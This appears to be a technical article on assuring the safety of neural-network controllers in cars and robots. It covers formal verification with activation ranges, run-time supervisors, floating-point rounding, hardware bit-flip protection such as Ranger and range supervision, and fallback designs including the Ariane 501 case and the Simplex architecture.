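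A proof from raw images was not feasible. Nobody can write "the road bends strongly to the right" as a set of conditions on pixels, and a network with millions of inputs and many layers is too large for exact verification. Allowing every pixel any value between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the verifier then always finds counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts dismiss as too unlike anything a camera would record.

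To express the condition, Cheng and colleagues trained a second network on the activations of a late layer. This "input property characterizer" outputs true if the image shows a road bending strongly to the right. The verifier searches B for a vector that makes the characterizer output true and the remaining layers steer far left. If no such vector exists, the property holds for every image whose activations lie in B, provided the characterizer is correct.

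The researchers built B from images of one section of the German A9 motorway, recorded in varying weather and lanes, so the proof holds only while a run-time monitor finds the activations inside B. A B that provably contains the activations for every possible image would make the monitor unnecessary, but it can be too large for the proof to succeed. Recording only the lowest and highest value of each neuron was often not enough, so in some cases they also recorded the difference between neighbouring neurons, as in the example above.

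With these assumptions they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. The unproved property matters just as much for safety, since a car that drives straight in a bend leaves its lane. The evaluation is preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor.

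The characterizer failed for some conditions. One trained to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because late layers discard information that the network does not need for its waypoint. A rule such as "do not steer left if a car is there" therefore cannot be stated in terms of those layers' activations, let alone proved.

Even a good characterizer misses some right bends, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that show a right bend but make the characterizer output false. Because γ is measured over all images, this probability can overstate how well the proof covers bends. Suppose 5% of images show a strong right bend and the characterizer misses 2% of those. Then γ is 0.1% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.9%, but the proof leaves out one in fifty of the images that show a bend.

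### Output ranges in a proof about the whole program

A network's output is usually the input to an ordinary program, and the output's range can help prove that program safe. Without information about the network, a program analyser has to allow for any output. If the network chooses a vehicle's acceleration, the analysis has to cover every acceleration at every step, and some sequence of them always ends in a crash.

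In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues connect two analysers to solve this problem, an approach they call neuro-aware program analysis. The program analyser calculates which inputs can reach the network. The network analyser calculates the possible outputs for those inputs and returns them to the program analyser, which calculates where the vehicle can be after the next move. The analysers repeat this exchange for each pass through the control loop until the ranges stop changing.

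They tested it on Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle has to reach a goal on a grid without hitting obstacles. The controller consists of about 400 lines of C code and a network with 14 inputs and 9 outputs, and makes up to 50 moves. To make the task harder, the program may replace the network's acceleration with zero if the vehicle is more than three cells from an obstacle. On the three maps, the combined analysis proved that the vehicle always reaches the goal without a crash from 216, 455 and 499 starting cells, the large majority of those possible. The program analyser alone could not prove this for any starting cell.

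The proofs took 12 to 19 minutes per starting cell on average. With less well-trained networks, the analysis proved fewer cells safe, partly because a proof can't succeed where the vehicle may really crash. But the method itself caused some of the failures. Christakis and colleagues describe a case in which the network can choose only move 1 or move 7 out of eight moves numbered 0 to 7. A single interval from 1 to 7 adds five moves that the network would never choose, and one of them may lead into a wall. They therefore used sets of several separate intervals.

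Racetrack needs no run-time check on the output, because the analysis derives the ranges from the network's own weights. Some networks are too large to analyse this way. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the perception network out of the analysis and calculate the weakest assumption about its outputs that still keeps the rest of the system safe. A supervisor can then check at run time whether the outputs satisfy this assumption. The assumption covers sequences of outputs, so it can permit a single odd estimate but forbid a series of them. The researchers illustrate the method with a system that guides aircraft.

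### A large model with a small verified part

The most direct recent application is FEARL, a robot controller made of two networks and described in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026). A foundation model reads images and instructions and passes a vector of 12 to 128 numbers to a much smaller network with two layers of 32 neurons. The smaller network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action.

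The foundation model's last step applies tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, so the developers do not have to estimate the range of the intermediate vector from data. The assumption that the vector stays in range holds by construction, except for NaN. The safety condition has to hold for every vector in this range, so even if the foundation model's output is completely wrong for the image, the small network cannot output a forbidden action in the part of its input space that the proof covers.

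The verifier divides the small network's possible inputs into a certified region and a remainder. In operation, an action passes unchanged if the current input lies in the certified region. Otherwise, a run-time "shield" tests the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The region check is a membership test on an intermediate value, but failing it triggers the shield's test instead of an immediate alarm.

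The certificate is statistical because the verifier works partly by sampling. With a chosen confidence, at most a share ρ of the certified region violates the safety condition. The robot may spend most of its time in a small part of that region, so violations can occupy a larger share of its operating time than ρ. Corsi and colleagues bound that share by multiplying ρ by the size of the certified region and by the highest density of the robot's visits. If ρ is 0.1%, the region fills 90% of the input space, and the robot visits its most visited inputs 50 times as often as it would if it visited all inputs equally, the bound is 0.001 · 0.9 · 50 = 4.5% of time steps.

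In three simulated settings, one of them with a four-legged robot outdoors, the shielded controllers committed no safety violations, and the shield seldom had to replace an action. The researchers also transferred the indoor controller to a real wheeled robot without retraining. The proof and these results apply only to hazards the safety sensors can measure. If a laser scanner does not register a glass door, the proof still holds for the reported distances, but the robot may drive into the glass.

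### A wrong perception inside the box

The same gap exists in any assume-guarantee argument. In the steering example, suppose old lane markings cause the network to produce h = (1, 1). This vector lies in B, and the output of 0.2 is within the proved range. If the correct steering value was −0.2, the car still leaves its lane. The proof and the check both worked, but the fourth premise is false because not every value between −1 and 1 is safe on this stretch of road.

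Tightening B does not solve this, because the right set of outputs depends on the vehicle's true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which assign a set of perception outputs to each true state. The set must contain what the network actually outputs in that state, and the controller must keep the vehicle in its invariant set whichever of those outputs it receives. Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. Developers can check outputs against the contract in tests because they know the true state, but in operation the supervisor needs an independent source for it. More generally, Zheng and colleagues note that not every verified property can be monitored at run time, and that a monitor is only as valid as the representation it reads.

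Another option is to accept that some perceptions will be wrong and measure how often. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) measures a network's errors on recorded data for each environment condition and calculates a bound on the whole system's error probability as the conditions change. The bound accounts for wrong values that are still in range, but only as far as the recorded data represent the conditions the vehicle meets.

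### A box too wide for a proof

The box in the steering example was only slightly too wide. Instead of adding the check on h₁ − h₂, the developers could have shrunk the box to [0, 1.8] × [0, 2.75], which gives outputs from exactly −1 to 1. The proof would then succeed, but the supervisor would reject some vectors that occurred in training. A larger B causes fewer false alarms but is harder, and perhaps impossible, to prove safe.

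When an alarm turns out to be harmless and the developers want to enlarge the accepted set, they need a proof that covers the larger set. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to avoid repeating the whole proof. The original proof provides a chain of sets, one per layer, such that each layer maps its set into the next. If the activations from the enlarged set all fall inside the original set at some later layer, the rest of the original proof still applies.

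In their example, the old set requires a neuron n₄ to stay between 0 and 12. The neuron computes

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃),

where n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) and n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When the two inputs grow from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.1], n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3.1, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12.4 for n₄. The true maximum is 6.2. To reach 3.1, n₁ needs a high x₁ and a low x₂, while n₂ needs the opposite, so they can never be large together. An exact method finds this quickly because it has to examine only two layers, and the old proof remains usable.

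After retraining, developers can test each layer separately to see whether it still maps its old set into the next one. For a waypoint network on a one-tenth-scale model car, reusing the old proof reduced the time for a new one to as little as 0.16% of the original. If retraining changes only the layers before B, the proof about the later layers still holds, although the new activations may fall outside B more often.

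Developers can also postpone part of the proof until the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for safety certificates that are neural networks. The monitor calculates which states the system can reach in the near future and verifies the certificate only for those states. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations of the certificate with little extra computation. The smaller region makes the proof easier, but the verifier has to finish within each control cycle and is a much larger program than a range check.

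### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network as if it ran in exact real arithmetic, but the device rounds after almost every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors could make two verifiers give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still fail to bound the deployed network's output.

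The order of operations matters as well as the precision. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can be 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. A graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next. None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested covered every precision and order of summation.

This is less of a problem for a small controller whose processor always performs the same operations in the same order. Interval bounds are then valid for the device if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, for which developers can bound the rounding error.

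A margin between the proved range and the safe limits also helps protect against rounding error. In the steering example, the proved range ends 0.3 short of the safe limit at the top and 0.7 short at the bottom, while the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is less than a millionth. The margin would not be enough for a network with very large weights that nearly cancel each other. Converting a network to lower-precision numbers changes it far more than ordinary rounding does, so developers should run the proof on the converted weights. They have to repeat the proof if a new compiler version changes the order of the sums.

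## Range limits against hardware faults during computation

A proof about a network no longer applies if the hardware miscalculates while running it, which can happen even in a device with no defect. Cosmic radiation, electrical disturbances or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse, or disturb the circuits that add and multiply. Such a fault is called a soft error because it does no lasting damage to the hardware. If the program then finishes with a wrong result and no error signal, the outcome is called silent data corruption. *BitIR* (2026), a study of faults in graphics processors, ranks this as the most dangerous outcome in operation because the application appears to finish normally.

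Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, which typically let it repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it does not protect the arithmetic circuits. A system can protect those by doing every calculation three times and taking a majority vote. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, put the overhead at 200%. They propose a method with much less overhead, which limits hidden activations to ranges recorded on training data. Developers also use such ranges to flag unfamiliar inputs, but this method replaces the out-of-range value and lets the network continue.

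### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The exponent sets the power of two, and the mantissa sets the position between that power and the next. Suppose an activation has the limits 0 and 8:

| Correct value | Flipped bit | Result | Within 0 to 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | no |
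| 1.0 | top exponent bit | infinity | no |
| 1.5 | top exponent bit | NaN | no |
| 6.0 | top exponent bit | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸ | yes |
| 0.5 | top mantissa bit | 0.75 | yes |

In a floating-point format with an 8-bit exponent, such as float32, 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, which raises the exponent to 254 and multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. Numbers from 1 up to 2 have a stored exponent of 127, so the same flip produces 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN. For numbers from 2 upwards, the top bit is already 1, and flipping it makes the number almost zero. A range check does not detect this change, or the change from 0.5 to 0.75 when the top fraction bit flips. It detects NaN only if the programmer wrote the comparison to reject it.

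Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined which bit flips cause misclassifications in three image classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. All the weights they looked at were smaller than 2, so the top exponent bit was always 0, and flipping any other exponent bit still left the weight below 2. Flips in the top exponent bit caused at least 99.5% of the misclassifications that resulted from a single corrupted weight. For activations, which vary more than weights, the share ranged from 96% in ResNet-50 down to 25% in AlexNet, and flips in other exponent bits or the sign bit caused the rest. No flip in the mantissa led to a misclassification in any of the networks.

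### Ranger

Chen and colleagues similarly observe that most operations in a network are monotonic, so increasing the error at an operation's input does not reduce the error at its output. An error that badly distorts the final result was therefore usually large where it arose, while the network can tolerate small errors. Their method, Ranger, reduces large errors to a tolerable size without trying to restore the correct value.

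Before release, the developers record the lowest and highest activations on training data, as they would for a box, but they set one pair of limits for each layer rather than for each neuron. Chen and colleagues used 20% of the training data. If the activation function is bounded, as tanh is, the developers can use its bounds instead.

A script then inserts a minimum and a maximum operation after each activation function and after certain operations that directly follow one, such as max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Chen and colleagues give an example of why limits on these later operations matter. Suppose one ReLU layer has an upper limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000. Max pooling between them should output 2, but a fault changes the value to 1,026. If only the ReLU layers have limits, the second one reduces the value to 1,000, but by then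 the error has spread to every filter in the layer. Max pooling can't produce a value larger than its inputs, so its output can also be limited to 10. The next layer then receives 10 instead of 2, which is still wrong but far less harmful.

During operation, the network continues with the limited value instead of repeating the calculation. In one test, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the same fault resulted in an angle of 156.91°.

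### Fault injection in steering networks

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers and two networks that compute a steering angle from a camera image, Nvidia's Dave and a model from the company Comma.ai. In each run, they flipped one random bit in the output of one random operation. They did 3,000 runs for each of the three largest classifiers and 5,000 for each of the other networks. They assumed that error correction protects the memory, and they left out faults in the last layer. The main tests used 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which cannot represent infinity or NaN, but a flipped high bit still causes a large error.

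On average, a fault made the classifiers give a wrong answer in 14.92% of runs without limits and in 0.44% with them. For the steering networks, the result depends on how large a deviation counts as a failure:

| Steering angle wrong by more than | Dave, no limits | Dave, Ranger | Comma.ai, no limits | Comma.ai, Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 23.68% | 9.78% | 27.70% | 1.68% |
| 30° | 21.93% | 8.55% | 25.88% | 0.26% |
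| 60° | 20.07% | 7.07% | 24.13% | 0.01% |
| 120° | 16.02% | 4.01% | 22.20% | 0.00% |

Dave benefits much less. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's last step, an arctangent, which can turn a small remaining error into a large change of angle. They trained a new version that outputs degrees directly, and its rate of errors above 120° fell to 2.23% with Ranger. The paper's summary figure for steering, a drop from 23.76% to 2.49%, matches the average for the Comma.ai model and this new version. With the original Dave model instead, the average falls from 22.7% to 3.9%.

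Without faults, the limits did not change the accuracy of seven of the eight networks and very slightly improved that of the eighth. In VGG16, values exceeded the limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases on new data. Ranger added 0.53% to the number of arithmetic operations on average, and the measured running time rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

Developers can also set the limits below the highest recorded value. Chen and colleagues tried this on the new version of Dave:

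| Upper limit | Wrong by more than 15° after a fault | Wrong by more than 120° after a fault | Average deviation without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.88% | 19.23% | 2.65° |
| highest recorded value | 6.80% | 2.23% | 2.65° |
| 99.9th percentile | 5.65% | 0.27% | 2.88° |
| 99th percentile | 14.21% | 0.00% | 4.08° |

They call the loss of accuracy with a limit at the 99.9th percentile marginal, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large deviations, rose 41%, from 6.07 to 8.57. With a limit at the 99th percentile, the extreme errors disappear, but errors above 15° are twice as common as with the loosest limit. The network then steers less accurately all the time to protect against rare hardware faults.

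Ranger also helped when several bits flipped at once. With two to five flips in different values, the failure rate fell from 47.55% to 0.87% for two classifiers and from 58.38% to 6.97% for the steering networks. Even with Ranger, the steering networks failed more often with each additional flip. Chen and colleagues say this is because a steering angle has to be exact, whereas a classifier only has to rank the right class first.

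### Clipping or zeroing

Ranger clips values above the upper limit, which means it replaces them with the limit. The alternative is zeroing, which replaces them with 0. Suppose the correct activation is 0.5, the upper limit is 8 and a flipped bit produces 1.7 × 10³⁸. Clipping gives 8, which is 7.5 too high, and zeroing gives 0, which is 0.5 too low. If the next neuron multiplies this activation by 0.2, clipping shifts its sum by 1.5 and zeroing shifts it by 0.1.

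When a flip of the top exponent bit makes an activation huge, zeroing the activation always leaves a smaller error than clipping it to 8. The flip can have this effect only if the activation was below 2, so zeroing is wrong by less than 2 and clipping by more than 6. Clipping is better if there was no fault. If an unusual but correct activation reaches 8.4, clipping changes it by 0.4 and zeroing by 8.4.

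Geissler and colleagues compared the two corrections in 32-bit floating point. (They use the name "Clipper" for zeroing.) A weight fault stayed in memory for 1,000 images, and they tested 500 sets of such faults. For faults in activations, they used a new set for each of 100,000 runs. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, which makes the failure rates about four times as high as random flips in all 32 bits would. With ten faults at once, the networks misclassified these shares of images that they had classified correctly before:

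| Network and location of faults | No limits | Clipping | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weights | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, weights | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet, weights | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, activations | 37.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, activations | 40.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, activations | 31.9% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Clipping barely works against weight faults in two of the networks. A corrupted weight affects many activations in a layer, and clipping sets every one that is too large to the upper limit, so the next layer receives a strong false pattern. Setting those activations to zero instead just removes part of the information.

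Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about zeroing. In a small test, it caused VGG16 to give wrong outputs for three of five inputs. The two results are compatible because Geissler and colleagues had confirmed beforehand that no test image exceeded the limits without a fault, so their experiment could not show how zeroing affects a correct but unusual activation.

They also tried three corrections that use more information. The first, Backflip, guesses which bit flipped. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a number by 2¹²⁸, while flipping the next bit multiplies it by at most 2⁶⁴, so a value more than 2⁶⁴ times the limit must come from the top bit. Backflip sets such values to 0. It sets values between twice the limit and 2⁶⁴ times the limit to 2, and smaller excessive values to the limit. With a limit of 8, a corrupted value of 24 becomes 2 and one of 12 becomes 8. Backflip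 did about as well as zeroing. The other two work on whole feature maps, the grids of outputs that each filter produces. One scales the excessive values back into the permitted range, and the other replaces them with the average of the undamaged maps. Neither was better than zeroing overall, and both need more computation.

### The safety case of Geissler and colleagues

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step and an explicit list of assumptions. Geissler and colleagues outline one for range supervision, their term for checking and limiting activations in this way. The three subgoals of their case are that the system detects critical soft errors, corrects them, and does not make the remaining errors more severe.

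For the first goal, they flipped one random bit per image without correcting anything and recorded whether any activation left its limits. At least one activation did so in at least 98.9% of the cases in which the network silently misclassified the image. The alarms were less precise, since the classification stayed correct in about 18% of the out-of-range events from activation faults in VGG-16. The failure rates above are the evidence for the second goal.

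The tests for the third goal used pictures from traffic cameras. A mistake counted as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for instance if the network took a pedestrian for a car or for background. Without range limits, ten activation faults caused misclassifications in 20.1% of cases. More than three quarters of these were critical, because such faults tended to push the network's answer towards "background". Clipping and zeroing each reduced the total misclassification rate to 0.1% or less.

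The argument rests on assumptions that these experiments do not test. The soft error rate must be known, the simulated faults must resemble real ones, and the number format must have eight exponent bits. The system also needs a fallback or time to repeat the calculation when infinity or NaN appears, because Geissler and colleagues count those runs separately as detected errors. With ten weight faults, 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs produced infinity or NaN even with limits, so the 0.5% and 1.2% in the table count only silent failures.

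Intel offered the method in OpenVINO, its toolkit for running trained networks. According to OpenVINO's *Protecting Deep Learning Model through Range Supervision*, the experimental feature added a clipping layer after seven common types of activation function. By default it took the limits from 300 images, whereas Geissler and colleagues had used 143,000 for one of their data sets. With 300 images, a new image from the same source has a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding the upper limit at any given layer, which is tolerable with clipping but would be risky with zeroing. The optimisation tool that contained the feature has been deprecated since release 2023.0. The recommended replacement converts networks to lower precision, and the deprecation notice lists no successor for range supervision.

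### Transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional image networks, but many newer robot controllers use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, tested Ranger on transformers with more than 11 million fault injections in seven language models of 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters. They injected one fault per answer, flipping one or two bits of a 16-bit number, and counted a failure if the answer's meaning became wrong. With Ranger's limits, an average of 2.83% of faults still caused a wrong answer. Their own method, FT2, reduced this to 0.25%.

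Ranger does poorly because it limits only the outputs of activation functions, and many of a transformer's large matrix multiplications have no activation function after them. Sun and colleagues found that a layer needs limits if no activation function or scaling operation comes between it and the next matrix multiplication. Transformers also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If FT2 replaces a NaN with 0, the residual connection still supplies most of the information. A huge finite value needs correcting at once because it would otherwise be added to the sum and passed to later layers.

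These models also change the choice between clipping and zeroing. In normal operation, some of their layers produce a few activations in the thousands, while most are near zero. Sun and colleagues clip out-of-range values instead of zeroing them, because zeroing one of these large activations would remove a value the model depends on.

When Sun and colleagues took the limits from a different, unsuitable data set, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81% even without any fault. They compare this with the 0.92% to 3.03% of single-bit faults that lead to a wrong answer without protection, but the comparison understates the harm from bad limits, which affect every run, while soft errors affect very few. If a fault occurs in one run in a million, unprotected faults cause about 0.03 wrong answers per million runs, and the unsuitable limits cause more than 10,000. The test used only 50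 questions, so the figures are rough, but the difference is too large for this to matter.

FT2 needs no separate training data because it records the limits while the model generates the first word or word fragment of its answer. It then doubles these limits and applies them to the rest of the answer, which adds 3.42% to the running time. This works because the input for the first word is also part of the input for every later word. A steering network receives a new image in every cycle, so the same reasoning would not justify using limits from its first cycle.

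*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied a system closer to a robot. In a simulated game world, a language model plans the subtasks and a smaller transformer controls each movement. The computations used 8-bit integers, and the errors came from running the chip at a low voltage to save energy. The controller tolerated much higher error rates than the planner. A circuit that detects and clears abnormally large values removed the large errors, but smaller ones still disrupted the planner, whose normal activations include outliers that make it sensitive. *FT-Transformer* (2025) cites a similar finding for 16-bit arithmetic, where soft errors rarely cause overflow but can still reduce accuracy considerably.

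The basic idea of the earlier work also applies to transformers, because large deviations still cause much of the damage. However, developers can't reuse its choice of layers, and they have to test again whether to clip out-of-range values or set them to zero. They also can't assume that errors within the limits are harmless.

### How far the fault tolerance goes

Chen and colleagues report that Ranger makes networks 3 to 50 times as resilient. Whether that is enough depends on how often faults occur. They cite a limit of ten failures per billion hours from the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. If 1,000 soft errors per billion hours reached a steering network's calculations, Ranger would reduce the Comma.ai model's wrong outputs from 250 to about 5, averaged over the four thresholds in the steering table, which is below the limit. It would reduce the original Dave model's wrong outputs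 from 204 to 74, still above the limit.

However, a wrong output does not necessarily cause an accident. After a brief fault in the arithmetic, the network computes a correct angle from the next image, perhaps 33 milliseconds later, when the car has hardly turned. A corrupted weight, by contrast, stays wrong until the program reloads it. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated whole drives with a driver-assistance network. Random bit flips in its weights rarely caused a hazard, but flips selected for their effect often did. The average effect of random faults therefore does not bound the effect of the worst one. The study did not test range limits.

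Real faults may also differ from the simulated ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that errors in graphics processors form regular spatial patterns in the output instead of affecting single values independently. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) notes that most studies flip bits only in weights or layer outputs, which only roughly approximates faults in individual processor instructions. A regular pattern of moderate errors could stay within every limit, and the single-flip experiments would not show how a network reacts to it.

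Chen and colleagues found that range limits also do not help against faults in the last layer, because its values feed directly into the output. They suggest computing that small layer twice.

Range limits do not correct errors that a network learned in training. If a steering network fails to respond to parked lorries, its activations are still within the normal range when it approaches one, so clipping does not change its output.

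## Building the supervisor and choosing its reaction

Range limits inside a network replace a bad value and let the calculation continue, but a supervisor for a whole controller has to receive each value in time, keep running when the learned part fails, and react in a way that leaves the plant safer than the rejected value would have.

### Setting up the checks

Engineers start from the hazards and choose which signals to check based on where an error could reach the plant. For the rotor network, these are the outputs s and c, the flag that selects the network's angle, and the final voltage command. Each check needs a limit, a reason for the limit and a reaction to failure, and it helps to write down all three together. Without a defined reaction, a failed check only produces a log entry.

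The check belongs between the part that produces a value and the part that uses it. If the supervisor runs beside the controller as a separate task, the controller may act on a value before the check finishes. The supervisor should also copy the value once, check the copy and pass on that same copy, because the network could otherwise overwrite the value between the check and its use. If the network program crashes, its last output stays in memory and still passes a range check. AUTOSAR describes time stamps and sequence numbers that let the receiver recognise such an old value.

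The limits are numbers in memory too, so a bit flip can corrupt them. For example, if the change limit of 0.168 radians is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number and its top exponent bit flips, the limit becomes about 5.7 × 10³⁷ and the check silently accepts every change. To detect such corruption, developers can store a checksum with the limits and recompute it at intervals. Memory protection guards against a different cause, a faulty program writing outside its own partition. According to AUTOSAR, this protection halts the program before the write takes place.

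Partitions also keep a fault in the learned part from damaging the supervisor's data. But a slow network can still occupy the processor while the supervisor waits, so each program also needs a time budget.

The supervisor should log every violation with the value, the limit, the state of the plant, the version of the network and the reaction. Writing the log must not delay the reaction.

To test the supervisor, developers replace the network's output with values just inside and just outside each limit, NaN, a frozen value, a late value, or no value at all. They should measure what reaches the motor or the brakes, because a correct alarm is useless if the rejected value still gets through.

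Finally, every change to the system makes some of the limits obsolete:

| Change | What developers have to derive again |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Activation ranges, stored known answers, proofs about the changed layers |
| Different control cycle | Change limits, distances covered per cycle, failure counters |
| Different motor, brakes or operating conditions | Physical limits and invariant sets |
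| Different processor, compiler or number format | Known answers and their tolerance, rounding margins in proofs |

Physical limits usually remain valid after retraining, which is a practical reason to use them. Even so, Scholz and colleagues write that a model update must trigger a new assessment of the safety assumptions. A simple safeguard is to store a checksum of the weights with the limits and have the supervisor keep the network from starting if the loaded weights have a different checksum.

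### Clip, hold, substitute, switch or stop

Clipping to the nearest permitted value suits a limit that accounts for the state of the plant. In the braking example, the supervisor can replace a proposed acceleration of 0 at a gap of 35 metres with −0.99 m/s², because by the braking formula the car can still stop. Clipping is dangerous if the rejected value was nonsense. Suppose a network estimates the gap to an obstacle as 900 metres when the true gap is 20. If the permitted range is 0 to 200 metres, clipping gives 200, the most dangerous value in that range.

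Clipping can even make a correct angle wrong. If the rotor network outputs s = 1.8 and c = 0.6, the vector is too long but may point in the right direction, 71.6°. Clipping s alone to 1.052 changes the angle to 60.3°.

Holding the last good value works for quantities that hardly change within a few cycles, such as the temperature of a winding. The rotor moves 3.6° per cycle at full speed, so a held angle exceeds the 3° tolerance within one cycle. The supervisor can instead advance the angle using the measured speed. If that speed is wrong by 1%, the error grows by 0.036° per cycle and reaches 1° after 28 cycles, or 2.8 milliseconds. Any held or extrapolated value therefore needs an expiry time. A "path clear" flag is unsuitable for holding because its purpose is to show when the path stops being clear.

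A default value, fixed in advance, avoids this dependence on the past. The obvious default for "path clear" is false, but a steering angle has no obvious default, because zero is right on a straight road and wrong in a bend. The supervisor should also flag substitutes to the program that receives them. AUTOSAR suggests sending a qualifier with the signal for this purpose but provides no general mechanism, so each application has to define its own, such as a record that holds both the value and its quality.

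If the fault lasts, the supervisor has to switch from the network to a fallback controller. The switch is safe only if the fallback controller can keep the plant safe starting from its present state and does not depend on whatever caused the fault. For example, switching to a conventional rotor estimator does not help if it reads the same broken current sensor.

Stopping is the simplest reaction and suits a slow robot in a corridor. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Restarting the software is a milder reaction. AUTOSAR recommends it for transient faults and notes that it cannot fix permanent ones. A learned error counts as permanent because the restarted network gives the same wrong answer to the same input.

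### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed on 4 June 1996 because a computer detected an error and reacted by stopping. The software was conventional, but the error concerned an out-of-range intermediate value. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's attitude and movements. Its program converted a floating-point number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold at most 32,767. In flight the number exceeded that limit, and the conversion raised an error.

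The specification required the unit to respond to every such error by reporting the failure, saving the circumstances in memory and shutting down its processor. A second unit stood by, but it ran the same software and shut down at about the same time. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

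The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board called the decision to stop the processor fatal and attributed it to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken component is reasonable when a healthy back-up can take over, but a design error affects both units. The board suggested that the computers could have continued to supply their best estimates of the attitude. A crude substitute for the converted value would probably have sufficed because, according to *The Ariane 5 explosion*, the rocket no longer needed that value after lift-off.

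The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or far from their limits. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification.

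A ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the failure, according to the board, but nobody ran one. Investigators recovered both units from the debris and read the logged circumstances of the failure from the units' memory.

A learned controller's fallback has to work differently from the controller itself. Two copies of the same network make the same learned errors, so a second copy protects against a broken processor but not against an unfamiliar scene.

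### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Researchers developed it in the 1990s to try out new control software on running systems. In a learned controller, the network is the advanced controller.

The decision module needs the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe. This set is invariant under the fallback controller specifically. It may be smaller than the set of states from which some permitted action would keep the plant safe, because the fallback controller may not choose that action.

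The module must switch before the plant leaves the region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) lists three ways to ensure this. Engineers can shrink the region by the maximum distance the state can move in one cycle and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. They can simulate the proposed command for one cycle and check where the state ends up. Or they can compute every state the plant might reach in that cycle, which also covers disturbances but takes more computation.

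In the original design, the advanced controller stayed off after a switch until a person enabled it again. This is prudent if switches are rare, but after a single false alarm, the system goes without the network's performance for the rest of the trip.

Automatically returning control to the network requires a stricter condition than no longer meeting the switching condition. If the module returns control as soon as the state re-enters the region, the network may push the plant out again in the next cycle, and the two controllers alternate. Rapid alternation can make a plant unstable even if either controller alone would keep it stable.

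### Neural Simplex and the way back

Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control. The module can simulate the network and the plant for several cycles and return control only if no new switch would occur in that time, or it can wait until the state is far enough from the switching boundary.

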